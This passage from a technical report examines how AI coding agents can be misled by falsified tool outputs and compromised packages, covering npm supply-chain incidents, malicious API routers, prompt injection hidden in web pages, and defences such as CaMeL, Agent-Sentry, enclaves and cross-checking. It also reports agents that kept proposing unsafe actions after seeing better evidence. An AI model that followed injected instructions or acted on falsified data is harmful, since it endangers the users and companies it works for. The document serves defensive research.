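With a remote server, the client can hash little more than the tool's description. The operator of a tool described as "returns the latest security notices for a library" could change the code to return 4.1.9 as the fixed release without changing the description's hash. A signature on the description would show who wrote it, but the operator could still change the code.

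A hash of a local server's package pins its code, as long as the settings name that exact version. For a remote server, the user needs evidence about the program that is actually running. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to provide it, though the method was designed to identify agents, not tools. The agent publishes a commitment to its program, similar to a hash. It then proves that the committed program ran, using a zero-knowledge proof that keeps the program's private data hidden. The prototype checks such proofs in milliseconds, but producing one generally takes far more computing than running the program.

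Even this would not fix the answer. A program that faithfully copies a false entry from a database will have a valid proof.

### A trusted name with a new owner

Trusted publishing works only if npm identifies the right repository, and until October 2026 it could identify the wrong one. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that researchers at Bloom Security found this flaw. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same if the owner renames or transfers it, and includes that number in the identity token. But npm recorded only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a registered repository, someone else could claim the old name and publish the maintainer's package from it.

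This resembles the expired domains on Maven Central, where a right attached to a name remained valid after the owner no longer held the name. The npm flaw was narrower. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), it affected only packages that nobody had yet published from the registered repository. GitHub also permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, and Bloom left those out of its count.

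Bloom still found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them. It carried out the full attack on its own package. The release had valid provenance that named the attacker's repository. Since the attacker would have taken over the registered name, a user who compared names could have found the one they expected. Comparing the permanent numbers would have exposed the change.

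Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced a fix on 2 October. A new registration now expires unless the maintainers publish from it within 48 hours, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether the fix also covers registrations that had already produced a release. If The Hacker News is right about the conditions, those registrations were not exposed.

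Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom said it had blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. But an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious, and Adebayo doesn't mention any malicious code in this one. Bloom also estimated that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. These figures come from Bloom's own customers or similar organisations, and they are better evidence of how often agents install packages than of how often this goes wrong.

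### Valid provenance on malicious releases

Attackers have published malware with valid provenance in at least two other ways. One is to run their own code inside a genuine build, as an attacker did on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published within about six minutes. These versions carried a worm that stole cloud credentials and other secrets, and SLSA reports that it then spread to more than 170 packages.

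The attacker proposed a code change from outside the project. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's permissions, and the code left altered files in a cache that the release build also used. When the release build loaded those files, the code in them took the build's identity token and published the malware. According to the advisory reproduced by GitLab, the attacker never modified the release workflow.

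The provenance therefore named the correct repository, workflow and branch. npm's documentation says its short-lived publishing tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but in this attack malicious code extracted the identity token from the build machine's memory.

Some reports said the malicious packages had Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disputes this, because a Level 3 service has to prevent one build from tampering with another's cache and keep signing credentials out of the build's reach. It argues that a service meeting those requirements would have stopped this attack. The project is defending its own framework, but the requirements do match the steps the attacker used. It also concedes that GitHub's current route to Level 3 moves trust to whoever controls a shared workflow.

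In another incident, the attacker changed the source of an MCP server called dforge-mcp, so isolation would not have helped. According to research by the security company CloudSEK, reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026), somebody used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. They added malicious code and changed the release workflow to publish without human involvement. The genuine build service then built and published the package. CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got access, but suspects that a developer's machine was infected.

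The first malicious release was broken. The second, 0.2.21, gave the attacker remote control of any machine that started the server, and it was the package's latest version for about 36 minutes. CloudSEK wrote that provenance shows where a package was built, "not whether its source was honest". CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker compromised an organisation through this release.

npm's newest major version, 12, stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user approves them, as GitHub (2026) explained in a review of its security changes. That would not have stopped dforge-mcp, because its malicious code ran only when the server started. The same review describes a three-day waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Security updates skip the wait, so that projects don't stay exposed to known flaws.

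Judged against the published accounts, common precautions would have had these effects:

| Precaution | TanStack | dforge-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Installing from a lock file made before the attack | Keeps the malware out | Keeps the malware out |
| Waiting three days before installing a new release | Probably keeps it out; a public advisory appeared within five hours | Probably keeps it out; another version replaced it within the hour |
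| Checking that provenance names the expected repository | Passes the malware | Passes the malware |
| Building at SLSA Level 3 | Blocks the attacker's route | No effect, because the source itself was malicious |
| Having an independent party rebuild the package from source | Produces a clean package | Reproduces the malicious code |
| Requiring a second person to review changes to the source | No effect, because the attacker didn't change the project's source | Could block it, if the project has a second person and the account can't override the rule |

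SLSA also covers source code. Its source attestations record whether a project's review rules were in force when somebody added a commit. A company could refuse packages that lack this evidence. But many packages have only one maintainer, and a strict rule would exclude them along with the malware.

Both malicious TanStack builds failed because the project's tests caught a problem, but the attackers had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. SLSA points out that an alert for releases from failed builds could have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack instead learned of it from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026).

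### Automatic publishing or a person's approval

These attacks have led to disagreement over how maintainers should publish. GitHub recommends trusted publishing as a way to remove long-lived credentials from build systems, which it considers the most useful step a project can take. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, says publishing from a maintainer's own machine with strong two-factor authentication is the most secure option for many projects. It particularly recommends this for critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers.

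The better choice depends on which is easier to compromise, the build system or the maintainer's machine. The TanStack case supports the foundation's view. The dforge-mcp case is less clear. Trusted publishing meant that anyone who could change the source code could also release it, but publishing from an infected laptop would also have been risky.

npm has offered staged publishing since May 2026. The build system can only propose a release, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second authentication factor before anyone can install it. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for a malware scan before approving, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). With staged publishing, an attacker holding the stolen TanStack token could not have published anything unless a maintainer had approved the unexpected releases. New trusted-publishing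 registrations allow only staged releases by default, but maintainers can still permit direct ones.

Maintainers can also restrict which source branches may produce a release. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends this after another worm used stolen credentials to publish packages with valid provenance.

### Answers with no build to record

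A package file stays the same after the build. Security notices, search results and model replies have no build step and may change from one request to the next, so the server would have to sign each one as it sends it.

TLS does not leave a signature of this kind. The two ends of a connection share the secret keys that protect messages, so the client could have written any part of the recorded conversation itself. The harness can verify which server it reached, but it can't use a recording to prove this to anyone else. This matters whenever an intermediary reads the original source's answer and passes it on to the harness.

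A model provider could solve the problem for its own replies by signing each one together with a hash of the request. In the library example, if a malicious router changed 4.2.1 in the model's reply, the signature would no longer match. If the router instead changed the number in the security notice on its way to the model, the signed hash would differ from the hash of what the harness had sent.

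The second check would also reject some honest routers, because many of them convert requests from one provider's format to another's. Wu and colleagues mention proposed attestation formats that record such changes, and stress that the protection depends on what the provider signs. If the provider signs a reply's text but not its tool calls, a router can still alter the calls. The signature also doesn't prove which model produced the reply. Researchers have proposed separate methods for proving that, but these also need the provider's cooperation.

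Websites could use a more general standard, HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024. It lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request or response, including a hash of the content. Unlike TLS protection, the signature can remain valid after an intermediary decrypts the message. If the library's website signed its notices, and a company proxy or an MCP server passed on the complete signed response, the harness could detect whether the version number had been changed.

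To verify a website's signature, the harness would need the site's public key from a source it already trusts, and the standard leaves that to each application. The harness would also have to check the signature's date, or an attacker could deliver an old but authentic notice that names an earlier release as the latest fix. In the best-known uses of the standard among agents, the agent signs its requests to the website. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, has done this so that websites can recognise it, but these signatures don't help the agent judge the page.

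TLS session proofs need no changes to the website. They suit cases where an MCP server fetches a page for the agent and the harness never connects to the website. In systems such as TLSNotary and DECO, the MCP server and a verifier each hold a share of the session's keys and carry out the cryptographic steps jointly, so neither can forge the website's messages alone. The MCP server must commit to the encrypted reply before it can obtain the full keys, and it can later reveal the relevant part of the page with proof that the website sent it. If the harness acted as the verifier, an MCP server that replaced 4.2.1 with 4.1.9 could not produce a valid proof.

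AEGIS, a design that Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, protects messages that pass through an API router. Only the part of the router that handles readable messages runs in an enclave, a protected area of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs a statement containing the hash. A small program on the user's side checks this statement and compares the hash with the expected one before it sends any text over a connection that ends inside the enclave.

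The operator's other software still chooses which provider account to use and counts tokens for billing, but it never receives the conversation. The list of permitted destinations is part of the program in the enclave, so the operator can't secretly pass the traffic to another reseller. In the researchers' tests, four kinds of attack succeeded against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS: altering tool calls, substituting packages, misbehaving only under certain conditions, and copying credentials.

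The hash shows which program is running but not whether that program is safe, so somebody has to review the source code and confirm that it produces the same hash. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. When they planted ten violations of its security rules, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. This was a small pilot with planted violations, so it doesn't show how many real violations an agent would miss.

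AEGIS also doesn't convert between providers' formats, which is one reason people use routers. The operator can still see the timing and length of messages. The design doesn't address attacks that extract secrets from the hardware through physical access or subtle effects such as timing.

| Approach | What a pass proves | Whom the user must still trust | Cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies signed by the provider | The provider sent this reply, and sent it to this request if the signature covers both | The provider and the source of its public key | Well under a millisecond to sign | Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls |
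| HTTP message signatures | The holder of the key signed these parts of the message | The website and the source of its public key | Well under a millisecond to sign | Better known for requests than for answers |
| TLS session proofs | The server with the certificate sent this text | The website, the certificate authorities and the verifier | Typically seconds for a small page, plus megabytes of extra traffic | Prototypes and some cryptocurrency services |
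| AEGIS | The expected program carried the messages unchanged | The hardware maker, the model provider, the certificate authorities and whoever reviewed the code | About six milliseconds a request | Research prototype |

The times in the first three rows are order-of-magnitude estimates, while the AEGIS figure is the researchers' measurement. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle to signed replies. Providers and websites would have to start signing, and harnesses would have to reject or flag answers without a valid signature.

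### Genuine records for the wrong release

None of these methods would help if an intruder controlled the library project's web server and changed the notice to name 4.1.9. A server that signs its pages automatically would sign the false notice too. A TLS session proof would correctly show that the project's website sent it, and AEGIS would carry it to the model unchanged.

The agent then installs 4.1.9, which the real maintainers released. Its hash matches, npm's signature is valid, and the provenance record lists the right repository and commit. Like TLS, provenance is evidence of where data came from and that nobody altered it, but not that what it says is true.

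Provenance is more useful for detecting substitutions. The stranger who published postmark-mcp could not have produced provenance from Postmark's own repository. The SLSA specification describes Level 2 as effective against such impostors if the user's software knows which repository to expect. An agent's harness could enforce this check for a company's approved packages. pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, also has a setting that rejects a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones, such as one uploaded with a password after a series of trusted releases.

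The records also help investigators trace an attack. The attestation for the malicious dforge-mcp release is still in Sigstore's public log and records the attacker's commit, so anyone can find the change that introduced the malware. In the TanStack attack, the provenance pointed investigators to a build system that had produced malicious packages even though the project's source was clean.

Once people know which release is bad, they can reject that specific release. CloudSEK advised companies to treat any lock file that lists version 0.2.21 of dforge-mcp as a sign of possible infection, and a company can search its projects for that version in minutes. But this only works after somebody announces the problem. When CloudSEK published its report eleven days after the attack, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an entry for the release, so a tool that relied on those databases would not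 have flagged it.

Tool outputs are harder to recall because they usually leave no record like a lock file, so a company has to rely on the harness's logs. If the harness saves any signatures along with the outputs, investigators can also show which source sent a false output.

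## Checking results independently and limiting the damage

A log can show which source sent a false output, but usually only after the agent has acted on it. To catch it earlier, the agent or its harness has to compare the output with something that the same attacker or fault could not have changed.

### When a second source helps

Suppose the harness in the library example asks three sources which release fixes the flaw, and accepts any answer that at least two of them give. Each source is false 1% of the time, the sources fail independently, and false answers match one another. The accepted answer is then false when two sources fail or when all three do:

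3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Now add a 0.5% chance that something all three depend on, such as one DNS resolver, corrupts every answer at once:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared component, so independence matters more than the number of sources.

| Sources | Chance that a shared component fails | Chance that the accepted answer is false |
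|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | None | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.53% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.28% |

These rates are only illustrative, and they describe accidental failures, whereas an attacker can target the shared component. The assumption that false answers match fits an attacker who gives the same false answer everywhere. Accidental errors more often differ, in which case the harness finds no majority and can stop.

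Sources can also be partly dependent without sharing one component that breaks them all. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between their answers, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero. With a correlation of 0.25, the average of even a thousand votes varies no less than the average of four independent ones.

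An agent's sources can look separate and still have a lot in common:

| Shared component | How it can falsify several answers | How to reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | It sends several names to an attacker's machines, though the attacker usually needs valid certificates too | Make one query through another resolver |
| Local network or company proxy | An intruder who controls a decrypting proxy can rewrite every page | Make one query from a machine on another network |
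| List of trusted certificate authorities | One compromised authority can vouch for several false sites | Pin the key of one source |
| Harness or API router | It can change the text after every network check has passed | Compare the answers on a separate machine |
| Upstream data | Several websites copy the same false record | Trace each answer to whoever first established it |

Two checks may rely on the same upstream data, which is easy to miss. OSV, the public vulnerability database, republishes advisories from GitHub's database, so an agent that consults both may read the same advisory twice. Similarly, certificate authorities test control of a domain from several locations, but an attacker with a stolen registrar account can pass every test by changing the DNS records they all rely on.

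### What tests of cross-checking found

The best evidence on independent checks comes from *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 48 kinds of task, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access rights, and turned them into 2,880 scenarios, many with outdated data. An agent proposed an action, and two checks by small language models both had to approve it. The researchers varied whether the second check used a different model and whether it read an independent copy of the data. The table shows how often both checks approved an unsafe action.

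| Second check | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source helped almost four times as much as changing the model. The gain was largest when only the shared source was out of date. Two different models then approved 81.7% of unsafe actions when they read the same source and 7.3% when one of them read the independent copy. When every source was out of date, they still approved 41.4%.

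The checks also blocked useful work. With no checks, the agent acted unsafely in 44.2% of scenarios and reached its goal safely in 55.7%. With two models and an independent source, it acted unsafely in 10.1% but reached its goal safely in only 27.5%. The faults were accidental, and the checking models had only about four billion parameters. On questions about financial tables, which these models judged badly, an independent source didn't help.

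Agents often kept proposing unsafe actions even after seeing better evidence. Zheng and colleagues gave the independent copy to agents that had proposed 192 unsafe actions and let them reconsider, but 69.8% of the proposals were still unsafe. Dip and colleagues' warnings about false counts had a similarly small effect.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Voting does better in some settings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.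 It also cites a study in which combining models brought less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent.

An agent may also fail to use an available check. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and falsified one tool result in each.

| Checking policy | Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers | Claude Sonnet 5, correct answers |
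|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Compulsory review before answering | 100% | 100% |

The agents called the optional reviewer in only 7 of 54 runs and the optional calculation in 19 of 55. This supports making checks compulsory, but the perfect scores probably overstate how well the method works. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and the tool returned a false result only once per problem, so an agent that repeated its call got the correct result. Agents did this in 11 of the 55 runs with compulsory review.

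Real attackers may falsify every reply. When Tao and Yin let their proxy keep falsifying results, they found 101 runs in which an agent checked its answer and still adopted the false one. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check had also returned false data.

### Checking a result by its effects

Some results are easy to test without asking anyone else. In Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's study, for example, an optional calculation could check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

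The harness can check the library by running a test that triggers the flaw. The test should fail on the release the project uses now and pass after the update. If the agent has installed 4.1.9, which still has the flaw, the test should fail even if the security notice lists that release as fixed. But a test may cover only one form of the flaw, as the first Log4j repair did. And if the test comes from the same compromised website as the notice, the attacker may have written it to pass.

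*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the tools themselves. When a company approves an MCP tool, the paper's software sends it a set of test requests and stores the answers. Later it repeats some or all of those requests and rejects the tool if the answers no longer match. In 16 agent tasks with altered servers, the check reduced the number that received at least one false value from 15 to 9. Each check used up to 512 requests. The remaining false values came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. Every task counted as successful on the benchmark with or without the check, so the success rate would not have revealed the false values.

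The method works only if the tool is clean at the start and its answers stay fairly constant. Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues saw 7 of 59 real tools change their answers while their recorded versions stayed the same, and found no sign of malice. Three of the seven reported the weather. A feed of security notices would cause the same problem, because people consult it for new information.

### CaMeL: a plan that web pages cannot rewrite

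When no check is available, designers can still restrict what a doubtful output can affect. The best-known design of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no web pages or other untrusted content. For the library update, it would write a short program to fetch the security notice, extract the number of the fixed release, install that release, and report back. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the release number, the interpreter passes the notice to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only that number.

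The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A label stays with its value from one step to the next. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an email address taken from an untrusted message is still marked untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it.

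Suppose the security notice contains a hidden instruction to send the developer's files to a stranger. The instruction may change the quarantined model's output, but that model can't send anything. The privileged model never reads the notice, and its program has no step that sends files. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves for one example plan that this protection holds no matter how the quarantined model behaves, as long as the attacker can't read the arguments of refused requests.

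A false version number still gets through, because the quarantined model correctly extracts 4.1.9 from the notice and the program installs that release. The developer could write a policy that refuses every version number from a website, but it would also block the correct one, 4.2.1. A policy that trusts the project's own site would allow both. A purchasing agent would accept a false price from a shop's page in the same way. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a similar defence in which the quarantined model is told to copy numbers and short identifiers exactly, so it would pass on the false number unchanged.

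False data can also affect which of the plan's existing actions an agent takes. If the plan is to install an update only if a fix exists, a web page falsely stating that there is no fix leaves the flaw in place. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL, without its data policies, to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Advertisements made to look like cookie notices led the agent to click through to an attacker's site. The researchers added a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen, but the attacks still succeeded. The basic design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the extra check raised this to 6.57 times.

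*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original result as 67% of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection. A later revision of the CaMeL paper reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. So the protection lowered task completion only slightly there, but it hinders an agent more when the agent can't plan its steps in advance.

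### Agent-Sentry: limits learned from earlier runs

*Agent-Sentry*, first released in March 2026, learns from earlier runs what an agent normally does and looks for departures, so developers don't have to write policies. For each run, it records the sequence of tool calls and where each argument came from, such as the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted page.

When the agent proposes an action, a classifier compares the sequence and the sources of the arguments with those earlier runs. It doesn't interpret the text of the pages, so a persuasive instruction there can't affect its decision. The classifier allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear. For unclear actions, a fixed rule checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, have appeared in legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action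 with the user's request and short extracts from the pages. In the main test, only 3.1% of decisions reached that model.

*Agent-Sentry* compares itself with CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks:

| Defence | Legitimate runs allowed | Successful injections blocked | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier, tested on new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.3 seconds |
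| Agent-Sentry with simple rules, tested on new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.5 seconds |
| Agent-Sentry with simple rules, tested on the runs it had learned from | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.5 seconds |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.6 seconds |

The abstract presents the third row as the main result. The first two rows are a better guide to performance on new tasks, although the researchers point out that these benchmarks contain few legitimate runs to learn from. On their own larger collection, the trained classifier allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. CaMeL blocked the most attacks but also stopped most of the legitimate work. Its low score on legitimate work is partly due to the tasks from AgentDyn, whose creators found that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended ones.

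None of these percentages measures resistance to falsified outputs, because *Agent-Sentry* assumes trustworthy tools and excludes DNS spoofing and interception. It also excludes attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. Even within its scope, the researchers say a fake invoice resembling a real one may get through with the attacker's account number on it.

The false security notice resembles that invoice. The agent has often taken version numbers from such notices, so all three checks could reasonably allow the installation.

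### Isolation, reversal and timing

Isolation means running a risky step where it can reach little else. The harness, the application that runs the agent, could install the new release in a temporary virtual machine that holds no passwords or keys, so a malicious package could steal little. This applies least privilege to the package's own code. Isolation is less useful against an old, vulnerable release, which behaves normally until somebody attacks it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the harness the last programmable control point before a tool acts, which makes it a natural place to enforce these limits.

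A company can also prefer actions it can undo. The agent can make its change in a separate copy of the project's code and keep the old lock file, so a developer can reverse the update in minutes. Reversing the update restores the files, but it can't undo the theft of a password or recall an email.

If a service carries out a request but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again and cause damage by doing the same thing twice. Zheng and colleagues gave each request an identifier so that the service could recognise a repeat and return its earlier reply. None of 96 repeated requests took effect a second time.

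A correct check can also go out of date before the action. In another of their tests, there were 36 runs in which a separate program changed the database after the last check. Every policy that relied only on earlier checks then made the same 12 unsafe changes. A database that rechecked all the conditions at the moment of writing made no unsafe changes in any of the experiment's 216 runs. A harness can apply this to packages by approving a file's hash and having the installer refuse any file whose hash doesn't match.

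A waiting period for new releases, like Dependabot's, does little harm when an update only adds features. For a security fix, the company can test the release in isolation immediately, then wait only briefly, if at all, before using it more widely.

### When a reviewer sees the same false evidence

Tallam and Miller propose, but don't test, a scheme that matches the level of human approval to the possible harm. An agent can read public data after a basic check. To change the user's own files, it needs a quick confirmation if any of the data is untrusted. Irreversible or external actions, such as sending money, need stronger approval. The authors want to avoid prompt fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading.

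More review makes an agent safer but slower. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, the safest useful policy acted unsafely in only 0.8% of scenarios, but it referred 56.2% of scenarios to a person. The researchers assumed that the person always decided safely.

That assumption fails when the reviewer relies on the agent's evidence. Suppose the approval request reads "Install 4.1.9, which fixes the flaw according to the project's security notice", with a link. The reviewer follows the link and finds the same false page. Rereading it doesn't expose the falsehood, because the agent had read the page correctly. A colleague who opens the page on another network would catch a falsehood introduced by the office proxy, but not one on the project's own server.

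A better request would include facts from elsewhere, such as the date the registry received the release and the result of the test for the flaw. If 4.1.9 is two years old and the project announced the flaw last week, most developers would look again. The harness can compare the dates itself, but it should ask for review rather than refuse outright, since projects sometimes release a fix before they announce the flaw.

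### The library update with these measures in place

| Measure | What the company does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sources | Its server, on another network, looks up the flaw in a vulnerability database | The database has copied the false notice, or has no entry yet |
| Compare dates | The harness compares the release date with the announcement | The attacker names a recent release that is still vulnerable |
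| Test the effect | The harness runs a test for the flaw before and after the update | The test misses a variant, or the attacker wrote it |
| Restrict the notice's influence | The notice can supply a version number for this library and nothing else | The number is false |
| Isolate | The agent installs the release where it can reach no credentials | Harm appears only after the company puts the release into use |
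| Keep the change reversible | The agent works in a separate copy and keeps the old lock file | Reversal brings back the old flaw and can't undo a theft |
| Delay | The company waits briefly before wider use | The old flaw stays open, and nobody else may notice the problem in time |
| Ask for approval | A developer reviews evidence from outside the notice and approves the file's hash | The developer approves out of habit, or all the evidence has one origin |

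If an intruder has changed only the project's web page to name 4.1.9, the date comparison or the test will probably expose the error before anyone uses the release.

The measures are weaker against someone who has taken over the maintainers' accounts. This attacker can publish a malicious release and a notice recommending it, and the vulnerability database may repeat the notice. The date looks right, and the release may also fix the original flaw and so pass the test. Isolation can still protect the company's credentials during installation, and a delay may give outside researchers time to report the attack, as they did within hours for TanStack. If the release is already in use, the company has to remove it and replace any credentials the malicious code could have reached.
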